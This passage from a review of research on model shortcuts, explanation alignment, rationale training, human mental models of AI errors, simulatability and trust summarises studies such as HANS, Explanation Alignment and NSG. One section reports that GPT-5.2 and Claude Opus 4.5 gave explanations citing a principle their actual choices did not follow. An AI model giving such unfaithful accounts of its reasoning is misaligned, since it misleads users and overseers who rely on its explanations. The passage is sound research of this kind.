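- Subsequence: a premise entails any unbroken run of its words. "The doctor near the actor danced" would then entail "The actor danced".
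- Constituent: a premise entails every complete phrase in its grammatical structure. "If the artist slept, the actor ran" would then entail "The artist slept".

A model could easily learn these shortcuts from MNLI. Of the dataset's 392,702 training pairs, McCoy and colleagues counted 2,158 that support the overlap shortcut and only 261 that contradict it. In 133 of those 261, the premise contains a negation that the hypothesis lacks, so a model could handle them by learning another shortcut about negation.

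McCoy and colleagues generated the 30,000 sentence pairs in HANS from 30 templates. In half of the pairs the shortcut gives the right answer, and in the other half it gives the wrong one. This design distinguishes a model that uses shortcuts from a weak model, which would make mistakes in both halves. McCoy and colleagues tested BERT and three older models. BERT got 84% of the answers right on MNLI. On HANS, all four models were almost always right where the shortcut worked, but where it didn't, they mostly scored below 10%, although guessing would have given 50%. BERT scored 0% on pairs that only swap subject and object. Crowd workers found HANS hard too, but they got 75% right in one half and 77% in the other, so they were probably not using the shortcuts.

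To fix this, McCoy and colleagues added 30,000 pairs of the kinds found in HANS to the training set, about 8% of its size, and most of the models then did very well on HANS. The improvement didn't always extend to kinds of sentence left out of the new data. BERT got 0% on passive sentences that do entail the hypothesis, perhaps because it had learned a new shortcut from the other passive examples, that a passive premise never entails the hypothesis.

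A test like HANS can detect only shortcuts that somebody already suspects. Measuring alignment is appealing because people need to say only which evidence should matter, which is much easier than listing everything that shouldn't.

### A coloured square and a smile

The clearest demonstration that this can work comes from images. In *Explanation Alignment*, Bang, Boggust and Satyanarayan added a small coloured square to the corner of every picture in MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. In one version of the training data, each digit had its own colour (red for 0, orange for 1 and so on). In the other, the colours were random. They trained a colour model on the first version and a shape model on the second. For every test image, they computed a gradient for each pixel and checked where the most important pixel was.

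| | Shape model | Colour model |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy when colours match digits | 98.1% | 99.6% |
| Accuracy when colours are random | 98.1% | 46.1% |
| Most important pixel on the digit | 69.9% | 4.8% |
| Most important pixel in the square | 0% | 93.7% |

The colour model looks slightly better on data where colours and digits match. But its most important pixel is almost never on the digit, and it gets fewer than half of the images right once the colours are random. Knowing the outline of the digit was enough to reveal the problem, without having to guess that the model was using the square.

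However, the measure is crude. A model that used only colour would get about 10% right with random colours. The colour model got 46.1%, so it had learned quite a lot about shapes, which its score of 4.8% doesn't reflect. The shape model was working properly, but its most important pixel was off the digit in three images out of ten. One likely reason is that empty space matters too. Closing the gaps on the left of a 3 turns it into an 8, and Ross and colleagues had noticed that gradients sometimes pick out such places.

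Bang and colleagues then tried a bias that occurs naturally. In CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs, people with black hair are more likely to be smiling than people with blond hair. They exaggerated this bias to 100 to 1 in the training data and 10 to 1 in the test data, and trained a model to recognise smiles. It was right on 93.6% of the test images but only 66.2% of a balanced test set. For the two rare combinations of hair and expression, it got 15% and 47% right. Its most important pixel was never on the mouth. A model trained on balanced data scored about 92% on both test sets, and its most important pixel was on the mouth in 26.3% of images.

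A further experiment makes it less clear that this was another successful warning. Bang and colleagues trained three models on the same balanced data. The most important pixel was on the mouth in 84% of images for model A, 39% for model C and 0.2% for model B, which relied more on the nose. Someone who checked only for reliance on the mouth would suspect model B as much as the biased model, even though all three models recognised smiles about equally well (92–93%). A smile changes the whole face, and Bang and colleagues point out that cheeks and eyes are legitimate evidence too. People who state their expectations too narrowly will therefore get false alarms.

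Bang and colleagues also scored 195 existing classifiers for ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, against boxes that people had drawn around the objects. Accurate models did not always have high alignment. Some aligned models were also inaccurate, possibly because a shortcut can lie inside the object, as when a model recognises apples only by their red colour. The scores also depended on the attribution method, with overlap ranging from 0 to 0.2 for one method and from 0.1 to 0.6 for another. Transformers scored lower than older designs partly because their gradients form rectangular patches, so Bang and colleagues advise against comparing the two.

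They then tested directly whether better-aligned models adapt more easily to a new set of images, CIFAR-100. They had expected a correlation but found none. They suggest that this kind of alignment may not be necessary for CIFAR-100, because its pictures are small and simple and most show a single object. Even if that is right, their study gives good evidence that alignment can expose a planted shortcut, but no evidence that it predicts how ordinary models will perform elsewhere.

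### Why text is harder

The coloured square and the digit are in different places, as are the hair and the mouth. Some shortcuts in text are also separate from the evidence people expect a model to use. Ross and colleagues trained a classifier to tell posts in an atheism newsgroup from posts in a Christian one, and it reached 94% accuracy. It counted "church" and "service" towards Christianity, as one would expect, but it also counted "13" towards Christianity and "edu" towards atheism. Anyone who compared these words with a human rationale would see that something was wrong.

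Word-level alignment, however, can hardly detect reliance on word overlap, the best-documented shortcut in NLI. "The doctors visited the lawyer" doesn't entail "The lawyer visited the doctors". A person who had to mark the words that show this would mark "doctors", "visited" and "lawyer", because the answer depends on who visited whom. A model that only checks whether the same words occur in both sentences also relies on those three words. Its word scores could be the same as those of a model that took account of who visited whom, because word scores can't express how a model used word order. This limitation may be why Importance Alignment didn't predict accuracy on HANS.

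When a model relies on words that people would ignore, the mismatch can reveal a shortcut. A match is much weaker evidence that the model has no shortcut, since it may be misusing the words people expect it to use.

### Training the mismatch away

If a developer finds that a model relies on the wrong evidence, the obvious next step is to train it not to. Ross and colleagues did this by adding a term to the loss, the quantity that training tries to make as small as possible:

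L = −Σₙ Σₖ yₙₖ log ŷₙₖ + λ₁ Σₙ Σⱼ (Aₙⱼ × ∂/∂xₙⱼ Σₖ log ŷₙₖ)² + λ₂ Σᵢ θᵢ²

The first term encourages right answers, because it is small when the model gives the correct labels high probabilities. For each example n, yₙₖ is 1 if k is the correct label and 0 otherwise, and ŷₙₖ is the probability the model gives to label k. The last term keeps the model's parameters θ small, a standard precaution against fitting the training data too closely.

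The middle term encourages right reasons. A person sets Aₙⱼ to 1 for each part j of the input that should be irrelevant and to 0 for the rest. The derivative, or gradient, measures how sensitive the model is to each part, so the term grows when the model is sensitive to a part marked irrelevant. λ₁ sets the term's weight.

Ross and colleagues penalise reliance on irrelevant parts but don't reward reliance on relevant ones, because the gradient can be small even for decisive evidence once the model is confident. They also prefer a penalty to deleting the irrelevant parts, since people may mark them imprecisely. λ₁ is hard to choose because developers normally pick such settings by accuracy on held-out data, which here contain the same shortcut. Ross and colleagues recommend raising λ₁ until the first two terms are about equally large.

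Ross and colleagues tested the method on digits with a grey patch in one corner. The patch's shade depended on the digit in the training data but was random in the test data. Ordinary training gave 99.6% accuracy on the training data and 55% on the test data. Penalising the model for relying on the patches raised test accuracy to about 96%, the same as for digits without patches. However, the researchers knew where the patches were. For cases where nobody knows, they suggest training a series of models, penalising each for relying on what the earlier ones relied on, and letting an expert choose among them. On the digits, one extra round of training was enough.

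In text, annotators normally mark the words that matter and leave everything else unmarked. Hartmann and Sonntag (2022), in *A survey on improving NLP models with human explanations*, describe the usual approach, which adds up the distance between the human mark aᵢ and the model's importance score âᵢ over all words:

L = L_task + λ Σᵢ dist(aᵢ, âᵢ)

The weight λ is often 1. This loss treats every unmarked word as irrelevant, which is a much stronger assumption than treating a grey patch as irrelevant. Hartmann and Sonntag found almost no studies that compared methods of learning from explanations. They cite one study in which annotators took twice as long to give a label and mark words as to give a label alone.

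### Do rationales help on unfamiliar text?

*ER-TEST* (Joshi, Chan and colleagues, 2022) was the first broad test, and its results were encouraging. The researchers trained a transformer on short film reviews and tested it on longer film reviews and on reviews of restaurants and products. For NLI, they trained on one dataset and tested on another. They tried 18 versions of the added loss, with three training runs each. None significantly improved performance on familiar data, but many did on unfamiliar data. Accuracy on long film reviews rose from 89.8% without rationales to 95.5% with one of the better versions, and the F1 score on the new NLI data rose from 46.2 to as much as 55.3. However, four of the 18 versions did worse on the long reviews than training without rationales, and one scored only 74.7%.

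Joshi and colleagues also used contrast sets, in which researchers make small edits to a text that change its meaning. These come closer to testing for shortcuts, because a model that relies on a superficial pattern will often get the edited text wrong. The score is the share of cases in which the model gets both the original and every edited version right. For film reviews, it rose from 73.9% to around 81% with the better forms of rationale training. For NLI, it was 16.8% without rationales and 19.3% at best with them. NLI is the task for which shortcuts are best documented, and training on rationales improved its score on a new dataset but barely improved its score on contrast sets.

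These gains don't show that the models had started to rely on the expected words. Ferreira, Titov and Aziz (2024), in *Explanation Regularisation through the Lens of Attributions*, checked this. They ran much the same experiment on reviews with 15 training runs per method, then measured the models' reliance on the marked words with attribution methods that had played no part in training. One of these, DecompX, traces each word's contribution through all of the model's layers. In this table, agreement with the rationales would be 100 if every marked word ranked above every unmarked one:

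| Training | Agreement, final-layer attention | Agreement, DecompX | F1 on long film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rationales | 35.6 | 57.5 | 91.0 |
| Rationales guide final-layer attention | 78.6 | 57.8 | 93.1 |
| The same, with close agreement required | 87.6 | 56.8 | 90.6 |
| Rationales guide attention across all layers, with close agreement required | 63.2 | 81.3 | 89.6 |
| Rationales guide gradients, with close agreement required | 63.9 | 64.8 | 75.8 |

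Ordinary training with rationales made the attention in the final layer look much more human, but the DecompX attributions barely changed. The model still relied on the same words as before, through earlier layers that the added loss did not cover. Even so, it did slightly better on long reviews, mainly because fewer training runs turned out badly.

Ferreira and colleagues had to guide a method that covers all the layers, and require it to agree closely with the rationales, to make the model really depend on the marked words. Performance then fell on both familiar and unfamiliar reviews. The drop to 75.8 is an average over widely varying runs, but the other results are consistent with it. Agreement with the rationales also did not predict which models would do well on unfamiliar reviews.

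This is the most direct evidence against the claim that relying on expected evidence makes a model more robust. But it comes from one model and one task, and a rule derived the training rationales from people's sentiment labels for individual phrases, so they weren't reasons anyone had given. Better rationales might not have hurt the model's performance as much.

It remains unclear why rationales help if the model doesn't rely on them more. Perhaps any extra constraint keeps a model from fitting its training data too closely, in which case nonsensical rationales should help too. *Does Self-Rationalization Improve Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* (2022) tests this for models that learn to write a rationale with each answer. Models trained on shuffled rationales were less robust than those trained on proper ones, so the content seems to matter, at least when models write their reasons.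 Rationales that only supported the right answer also worked better than free-flowing ones that contrasted it with the alternatives, even when both had the same maximum length.

*Learning from Sufficient Rationales* (Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens, November 2025) covers more tasks. Kamp and colleagues trained four small transformers (BERT, ModernBERT, Pythia and GPT-Neo, with 110 to 160 million parameters) on 14 versions of tasks such as detecting arguments or hate speech, natural language inference and finding names in text. They trained each model three times in the ordinary way and three times with rationales, using an added loss on its final-layer attention, then divided the F1 score with rationales by the score without. Rationales improved the average score in six of the 14 task versions for BERT and GPT-Neo, seven for Pythia and eight for ModernBERT, but many of these gains were inconsistent.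 By the paper's reported percentages, about 10 of the 56 combinations of model and task showed a consistent improvement, half of them with BERT.

In one comparison, the models were trained to recognise arguments on some topics and tested on others. With guidance on which words make the argument, BERT's score rose by 14% on new topics, compared with 1% on familiar ones. The argument from spurious correlations predicts this difference, because a model that has learned the vocabulary of the minimum-wage debate should benefit most from such guidance when the topic changes. But none of the other three models improved consistently on new topics. Since Kamp and colleagues guided only the final layer, BERT's gain also doesn't show that it relied more on the marked words.

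### When unexpected evidence is good evidence

Forcing a model to use only the marked words may do harm because the other words also carry information. Kamp and colleagues examined this using sufficiency, which they measured as the drop in the probability of the correct label when the model sees only the marked words, or rationale. They expected models to learn most from rationales that were nearly sufficient, but found no reliable relationship. Models did better on the texts where the unmarked words added most. For BERT, on the task where rationales had helped most, the difference between the top and bottom tenths of texts was 62 percentage points.

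Part of this result follows from arithmetic. If the model gives the correct label a probability 0.6 higher from the whole text than from the rationale alone, its probability from the whole text must be at least 0.6, so its answer must be right. The result is therefore weaker evidence than it looks that the other words are useful. It is still consistent with what Ferreira and colleagues found when they made a model depend on the marked words. For hate speech, Kamp and colleagues also found that training mostly worked better with every word that any annotator marked than with only the words that all of them marked.

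Evidence that surprises people can still be reliable if its connection with the right answer holds where the model is used. The asthma pattern was real, since pneumonia patients with asthma did return less often in those hospitals. But using the model to decide who needed urgent care would have been dangerous, because that care was the reason these patients had done well. A doctor's surprise would have been a good reason to investigate, but explaining the pattern required knowing how the hospitals treated asthma patients.

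The same goes for the Gemini screener's penalty for low rates. A low rate might be a sign of inexperience, or the penalty might only reflect how people write about cheap labour on the internet. Comparing the model with recruiters' rationales would show that the penalty is unexpected. An employer would have to look at how freelancers with low rates perform to find out whether it is a mistake.

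## Are people better served by a model they can predict?

Suppose the employer finds that freelancers with low rates do good work, so the Gemini screener's penalty is a mistake. The employer could try to fix the screener. A recruiter who knows about the penalty could instead keep using the screener, judge the low-rate applications herself, and accept its scores for everyone else.

Prasad and colleagues argue that a less accurate model may be more useful than a more accurate one if its mistakes are easier to foresee. A person working with a model can accept or override each output. If she has an accurate mental model of where it goes wrong, she can override it only there, and the two can do better together than either would alone. If her mental model is wrong, she will accept bad outputs and waste time redoing good ones.

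### Learning where a model errs

In *Beyond Accuracy*, Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) define a model's error boundary as the line between the cases it gets right and those it gets wrong. For example, a hospital model might be wrong only about older patients with high blood pressure and younger patients with low blood pressure. Bansal and colleagues expected a boundary to be harder to learn if the rule behind it is complicated or has exceptions, or if each case has many features that might matter. Exceptions can appear even when the model is consistent. If it uses test results that the doctor can't see, it may be right about one patient and wrong about another who looks the same to her, so its mistakes will seem random.

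They tested this with an online game in which paid workers decided whether objects on an assembly line were defective. For each object, an AI system called Marvin made a recommendation, and the worker could accept it or press a button to compute the right answer. Accepting a correct recommendation earned 4 cents, accepting a wrong one cost 16 cents, and computing the answer earned nothing. The right answers were random, so workers couldn't get better at the task itself and could only learn when to trust Marvin.

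In one version, Marvin was wrong about every small circle. After accepting a wrong recommendation, one worker started computing the answer for small red circles. She still accepted recommendations for small blue circles, which cost her more money, and she worked out that colour didn't matter only after another mistake. Most of her wrong decisions came in the first 45 rounds or so. On average, workers also moved closer to the best possible strategy as they played. They earned more when Marvin's mistakes followed a simple rule ("red squares") than when they followed a double one ("red squares and small circles"), and they generally earned less when the objects had more visible features. Bansal and colleagues conclude that developers should consider how simple and consistent a model's mistakes are, as well as how many it makes.

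The game isolates the effect of the mental model but also exaggerates it. A doctor has her own opinion of each patient and may notice a strange recommendation even if she knows nothing about the model. Bansal and colleagues also excluded the lowest-scoring quarter of workers to remove people who weren't really trying. This probably removed some who had tried and failed to find the rule, so the results may make learning it look easier than it is.

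People who know a model's weak spots can work around them as well as override the model. *Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models* (2021) describes a study in which people played a combat game with AI systems that the researchers had sabotaged. One system stopped attacking whenever an enemy was in the bottom left quadrant and the player had an odd number of marines. Players who understood this could lure enemies out of that quadrant and keep the AI switched on. The paper suggests that a simpler, more consistent but less capable AI may be a better team member than a complex, more capable one.

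### When an update moves the mistakes

People spend time learning where a model errs, and a new version can make that knowledge worthless. In *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (2019), Bansal, Nushi and colleagues give the example of a doctor who uses a model that is 95% accurate at predicting which patients will return to hospital. After a year, she has learned that she can trust it on elderly patients. The developer then replaces it with one that is 98% accurate but makes its mistakes on elderly patients. The doctor doesn't know this, so some of those patients may get the wrong care.

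They used the assembly-line game to test this. Marvin was right 80% of the time for the first 75 objects and 85% of the time for the next 75. For some workers, after the update Marvin made only some of its old mistakes, for example on small blue squares instead of all blue squares. These workers earned more after the update. For others, Marvin started making mistakes on objects it had got right before, and they earned less than they would have with the old, less accurate version.

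The payoffs explain much of this result. A worker who knew exactly when the old Marvin was wrong could earn $2.40 on the last 75 objects by accepting the 60 correct recommendations. With the new version, she could earn at most about $2.55. The update could therefore gain her only about 15 cents, less than the 16 cents she would lose by accepting one wrong recommendation. For someone who had learned nothing and accepted every recommendation, the update would raise expected earnings from zero to 75 cents. When mistakes are serious, predictability is worth some loss of accuracy to experienced users, but people who can't tell good outputs from bad ones are better off with the more accurate model.

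Bansal and colleagues measure how far an update preserves what people have learned with a compatibility score. It is the share of cases the old model got right that the new model also gets right:

C(h₁, h₂) = Σₓ A(x, h₁(x)) · A(x, h₂(x)) / Σₓ A(x, h₁(x))

Here h₁ is the old model, h₂ is the new one, and A is 1 if the model's output for case x is right and 0 otherwise. Suppose the old model is right on 80 of 100 cases, and the new one is right on 72 of those 80 and on 13 of the other 20. Accuracy rises from 80% to 85%, but the new model's compatibility score is 72/80, or 0.9, because it makes eight mistakes that the old model didn't make.

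Ordinary training does nothing to keep this score high. Bansal and colleagues trained classifiers on 200 examples, trained new ones on 5,000, and compared how well they predicted reoffending, loan default and death in hospital. The new classifiers performed better every time, but their compatibility scores ranged from 0.40 to 0.76. The lowest score was for a simple type of classifier that predicted deaths in hospital. Its new version was wrong in 60% of the cases that the old one had got right. That new version can't have been very accurate, though. If the old one was right at least half the time, the new one was right at most about 70% of the time. Going from 200 examples to 5,000 is also a drastic update.

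Their remedy adds another term to the loss, which counts the new model's loss a second time on the examples the old model got right, multiplied by a weight the developer chooses. For the simple classifiers, a small weight improved compatibility considerably and reduced accuracy only a little, while a large weight reduced accuracy more. Users may trust a model on different cases, so *Personalization in Human-AI Teams* (2020) adapts the method to individual users. The benefit varied widely between users.

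A developer can also tell people where a model errs. *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior* (2023) proposes short descriptions of how an AI system performs on particular groups of cases. The developer could revise these descriptions after an update. But the developer has to know which groups to describe, which is manageable for a model that predicts whether patients will return to hospital and much harder for one that answers questions about anything.

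### When people choose the questions

With a language model, people decide whether to accept an answer, but before that they decide what to ask. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, study this choice. A benchmark measures performance on a fixed set of questions:

Σₓ p(x) · t(x, f(x))

For each question x, p(x) is its share of the benchmark, f(x) is the model's answer, and t is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. When people choose the questions, the formula becomes:

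Σₓ h(x | f) · t(x, f(x))

Here h(x | f) is the fraction of the questions people give model f that are question x. Unlike p, it depends on the model, because people choose questions they believe the model can answer.

As a result, a model that is at least as good on every question can do worse in use. Vafa and colleagues' example involves two models that always get arithmetic right. Model A can't do anything else. Model B can also do multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus, which people normally learn first. A user tries both and correctly concludes that A can only do arithmetic. She sees B solve some hard problems and wrongly concludes that it can do all mathematics. With 100 questions of each kind, the results are:

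| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 100 right | 100 right |
| Single-variable calculus | 0 right | 0 right |
| Multivariable calculus | 0 right | 100 right |
| Accuracy on all 300 questions | 33% | 67% |
| Questions the user gives it | 100 | 300 |
| Accuracy on those questions | 100% | 67% |

Model B has twice the benchmark score of model A, but a third of the answers the user gets from B are wrong, while all of A's are right. B gives her 100 more right answers than A and 100 wrong ones, so A is the better choice only if a wrong answer does more harm than a right one does good. The formula leaves out this tradeoff because it is an average and ignores how much work the model does.

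Vafa and colleagues also prove that for any two models where one is at least as good on every question, and neither is always right or always wrong, people could choose questions in a way that makes the other model perform better. This shows only that such a reversal is possible. How often it happens depends on how people generalise from the answers they have seen.

In an online survey, Vafa and colleagues asked people how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly. They then showed each person how the model had answered a different question and asked whether this changed their estimate. Their term for how people revise these estimates is the human generalization function. The questions came from 79 tasks in two benchmarks, covering subjects from law to logic puzzles. Most randomly chosen pairs of questions didn't change anyone's estimate, since people don't judge a model's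 arithmetic by its right answer about a sitcom. So the researchers trained a model to find pairs that were likely to change people's estimates and used these more often, collecting 18,972 judgements in all.

People's generalisations were fairly regular. A version of BERT trained on the judgements could predict from the text of two questions whether seeing one answered would change people's minds about the other. Given one pair that changed minds and one that didn't, it ranked the first higher 81% of the time. It predicted that people change their minds more often after a wrong answer than after a right one. It also seems that when a model answers an easy question correctly, people learn little about whether it can answer a hard one, but when it gets the easy question wrong, they expect it to fail on the hard one too.

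Language models don't always fail in that order. Llama-2 70B, a 2023 model, correctly worked out an economic quantity but got a basic arithmetic sum wrong. It tracked the positions of three football players as they swapped places, then failed on a puzzle with almost the same wording. It knew what Hume thought morality was based on, but couldn't tell which was clearly wrong, stabbing somebody or taking away a son's games. In each case, people who had seen the model's correct answer became more confident that it would get the other question right. Vafa and colleagues picked these examples to illustrate the problem, so the examples don't show how common it is, and newer models may pass all three. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, similarly warn that general-purpose models can create an illusion of competence at everything.

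### Did larger models really do worse?

The best-known result from Vafa and colleagues is that larger models did worse where mistakes are costly. They scored eight language models on how well people's beliefs matched what the models could do. For each question, the score is

y·b + α(1 − y)(1 − b)

where y is 1 if the model's answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, and b is the person's confidence that it will be right. The score rewards confidence in right answers and doubt about wrong ones. α sets how much the wrong answers count. A value of 1 suits a person who uses the model whenever she is more than 50% confident, and a value of 99 suits someone who must be 99% confident. Vafa and colleagues averaged the scores and rescaled them to lie between 0 and 1:

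| Confidence the user requires | 50% | 90% | 95% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca 7B (small) | 0.466 | 0.397 | 0.393 | 0.392 |
| Llama-2 70B | 0.512 | 0.393 | 0.384 | 0.381 |
| GPT-4 | 0.569 | 0.408 | 0.386 | 0.379 |

Of the eight models, GPT-4 scores best in the 50% column and worst in the 99% column. Vafa and colleagues conclude that large models can create false confidence, leading people to use them for questions the models can't answer.

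However, the reversal is only 0.013, which could be chance with 500 sampled pairs of questions. In the last column, almost all the weight falls on questions the model got wrong, so the score is close to people's average doubt about those questions. Scores of 0.379 and 0.392 mean that people were a little over 60% confident in wrong answers from both GPT-4 and Alpaca. The beliefs are also the BERT model's predictions, not the beliefs of people who had used GPT-4 or Alpaca, and nobody in the study chose which questions to ask.

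The rescaling causes a more serious problem, because it removes most of the benefit of making fewer mistakes. Suppose a large model gets 20 of 100 questions wrong and a small one gets 60 wrong, and people accept 63% of the large model's wrong answers and 61% of the small one's. The small model would score better in the last column, but people would accept about 37 wrong answers from it and only 13 from the large one. The result therefore means people were no better at spotting a large model's mistakes than a small model's. That matters, but it doesn't show that people are safer with the small model.

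The study does show convincingly that one answer is a poor guide to the next. But its participants saw only one answer before they judged, while Bansal and colleagues' workers needed dozens of rounds to learn a rule about shapes and colours. Vafa and colleagues point out that people may generalise differently as they get to know language models better.

### Do explanations help with prediction?

People can't tell from a model's answer about one patient whether the patient's age made a difference, but they might be able to tell from an explanation. Simulatability is the ability to predict a model's outputs on new inputs. Researchers usually test it with counterfactuals, which are changed versions of an input. An observer sees a question and the model's answer, with or without an explanation of that answer, and then predicts how the model will answer a changed version of the question.

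Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, turn the difference into a score called Normalized Simulatability Gain (NSG):

NSG = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

The denominator is the largest gain in accuracy that explanations could produce. If observers predict 70% of the answers correctly without explanations and 80% with them, the explanations have removed 10 of the 30 percentage points of error, so NSG is about 33%. NSG is 100% if observers predict every answer correctly with the explanations, 0% if the explanations don't change accuracy, and negative if they reduce it.

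Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models, including versions of GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3. They gave the models descriptions of people from seven datasets and asked for yes-or-no judgements, such as whether a patient has heart disease or an employee is about to leave. One dataset consisted of moral dilemmas about self-driving cars. For each counterfactual, they used another real case from the same dataset that differed in at most two features, which gave them 7,000 pairs. Using real cases avoids the absurd combinations of symptoms that invented changes could produce.

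Explanations improved predictions for every model. NSG ranged from 11.0% to 36.5%, or 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points of accuracy. NSG rose with model size in one family of small open models but showed no clear trend among the commercial ones. It also varied by subject, from an average of 6% on the moral dilemmas to 43% on diabetes.

Mayne and colleagues treat NSG as a measure of faithfulness because a faithful explanation should help an observer predict what the model does with similar inputs. But an explanation that misstates how the model reached its answer could also help if, for example, it makes sensible remarks about heart disease and the model's answers are mostly sensible. To test this, Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer. NSG fell from 35.9% to 31.7% for the GPT-5 models and by 1.7 to 3.0 percentage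 points for the other four families.

They take this as evidence that models have some knowledge of themselves that an outside model lacks. The drop was consistent, so this may be right. But across the five families, explanations by an outside model produced about 88 to 95% of the benefit. The observers could therefore have learned most of what they did about the case from another competent model's explanation, so a high NSG is only weak evidence that an explanation describes how the model decided.

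Some explanations misled the predictors. Mayne and colleagues call an explanation highly misleading if all five of their predictors got the answer wrong after reading it, which happened in about 15% of cases for the smallest model and 6 to 9% for the leading commercial ones. In one dilemma, a car would kill four men if it went straight on and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 answered that the car should go straight on, explaining that the numbers were equal and that it followed the principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it answered that the car should swerve. Under its stated principle, the car should have gone straight on again, but the model chose the option that killed the men both times. Claude Opus 4.5 did much the same.

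Most misleading explanations didn't hide a bias of this kind. When models predicted people's incomes, explanations were more often misleading if the two people differed in education or occupation than if they differed in sex, race or age. Mayne and colleagues suggest that models mostly struggle to describe how they use the features that matter to the task. Some failures have nothing to do with the explanation, because a model may answer the same question differently each time. For one model with an NSG of 35.6%, the researchers estimated that even a predictor who always knew the model's most likely answer would reach only 77.8%.

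### Language models are not the users

All the predictors in this study were language models, which read every explanation in full and apply it to the next case without getting tired. The results may not carry over to a doctor with ten minutes per patient.

Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, tested people as well. They took yes-or-no general-knowledge questions, such as whether Aristotle used a laptop, and made seven altered versions of each. Twenty-eight volunteers saw GPT-4's answer to an original question, predicted its answer to an altered one, and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. They were right 61.4% of the time without explanations and 63.4% with them, a difference of about 15 predictions out of 700. That is an NSG of about 5%, and it could be chance. Yet average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 with explanations.

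The volunteers' notes help explain why. Explanations were useful when they stated a rule that applied directly to the new question. One explanation mentioned free school lunches for eligible students, and a participant used this to predict what GPT-4 would say about how many students are guaranteed lunch at school. But a convincing detail in an explanation could mislead people. One explanation compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, so a participant concluded that GPT-4 would call police work dangerous. Hong and Roth report that in cases like this, people had often been right before they saw the explanation.

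The questions were part of the problem. Predicting an answer about general knowledge requires knowing what the model treats as true, and an explanation of a different answer may not include that. Mayne and colleagues avoided such questions for this reason. But language models gained far more than people did from explanations of the same kind. A weaker model's predictions improved by about 30 percentage points and a stronger one's by about 15. These models could also decline to predict, so part of the improvement may come from explanations that led them to guess instead. On the questions that people had also answered, the language model's predictions matched theirs only about 60% of the time, which is low for yes-or-no questions. A large improvement in a language model's predictions is therefore poor evidence that an explanation would help a person as much.

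This is a small study of an older model, and it can't rule out that people would do better with the patient descriptions that Mayne and colleagues used. The increase in confidence is harder to dismiss than the increase in accuracy. If people feel they understand a model much better after reading its explanations but predict it hardly any better, they may stop checking its answers in exactly the cases where they should. (Whether people then accept more wrong answers is a separate question, which researchers study by having them accept or reject a model's advice.)

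The form of the explanation matters too. In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026), Hong and Roth compared explanations of three small open models that answered questions about Wikipedia passages. GPT-5-mini did the predicting. They measured how often its prediction exactly matched the model's real answer:

| Explanation | Change in exact matches, percentage points |
|---|---|
| Most influential word | −1.1 to +0.6 |
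| Most influential sentence | +9.9 to +16.9 |
| Explanation written after the answer | +2.8 to +4.5 |
| Reasoning written before the answer | +18.4 to +24.0 |

Showing a single influential word didn't help, presumably because a word out of context reveals little about how the model used it. This is a problem for anyone who hopes that word scores, like those behind Importance Alignment, will help users understand the model. Reasoning traces helped most, but mainly because they contained information about the passage. GPT-5-mini predicted one model's answers much better when it read another model's reasoning than when it read no reasoning. For Llama 3, the gain was 18.2 points, compared with 24.0 when the reasoning and answers came from the same model.

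### Right answers, likely answers and reasons

Bansal et al. and Vafa et al. tested whether people can predict when a model will be right, while Mayne et al. and Hong and Roth tested whether an observer can predict what it will answer. Alignment with expectations concerns what a model relies on, which none of the four groups varied.

A person can have one of these abilities without the others. The workers who learned to distrust Marvin on small circles didn't know how it reached its recommendations. Someone who can predict every score the Gemini screener will give still needs to know something about freelancers to tell which scores are mistakes. A doctor who learns how asthma affects the pneumonia model's predictions knows enough about asthma to override the model for those patients. Knowing what evidence a model relies on helps people foresee its mistakes if they know the subject well enough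 to judge that evidence.

Models that rely on the evidence people expect don't necessarily make the most predictable mistakes. The BERT model that McCoy and colleagues tested relied on word overlap, which no reader would expect, but anyone who had heard of this rule could have predicted most of its mistakes. A model that takes account of grammar would make fewer mistakes, but they might be scattered across unusual constructions that no user would think to check.

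If people predict an AI system's decisions by imagining their own, as Yang, Folke and Shafto propose, then they can predict a model that relies on the evidence they expect without first learning how it behaves. This advantage matters most for someone like a patient who asks a chatbot about a symptom once and never finds out whether the answer was right. A recruiter who uses the same screener every day and sees how the candidates it selects perform can learn to work around a strange rule, if the rule is simple and the next update doesn't change it.

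## Do explanations help people trust a model only when it is right?

Explanations made Hong and Roth's volunteers more confident but barely more accurate. A doctor or recruiter has to accept or reject each output, so it matters whether the added confidence leads them to accept more wrong ones. Prasad and colleagues count greater trust as a gain only if the model deserves it. Testing this requires a definition that separates deserved from undeserved trust.

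### Trust in a contract

*Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues, 2020) defines trust in terms of a contract, meaning some behaviour that a person counts on. She trusts a model if she believes it will behave that way and accepts the risk that it won't. The contract might be to diagnose patients correctly or to treat races equally, and she can trust a model with one contract and not another. A recruiter might trust the Gemini screener to notice missing skills but not to judge low rates fairly.

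On this definition, trust requires risk, so asking people whether they trust a model with a trivial task doesn't measure trust. Jacovi and colleagues judged that only two or three of the seven datasets in ERASER involve both real effort and a possible bad outcome.

A model is trustworthy if it can keep the contract. Trust is warranted if the model's trustworthiness causes it. For example, a company with a large budget may build both a good model and an attractive interface. A doctor who trusts the model because of the interface would keep trusting it if the model got worse, so her trust is unwarranted even though the model is good. *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (2023) also holds that trust can be appropriate without being warranted.

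Under this definition, researchers can test how much of people's trust in a model is warranted. They measure people's trust, make the model better or worse, and measure again. The more trust rises or falls with the model's quality, the more of it was warranted.

Trust is a state of mind, and reliance is a behavior. Ibrahim and colleagues point out that the two are only loosely connected, since people may accept an output because they are short of time. Overreliance means accepting a wrong output, but people can also rely too little on a model and reject correct ones.

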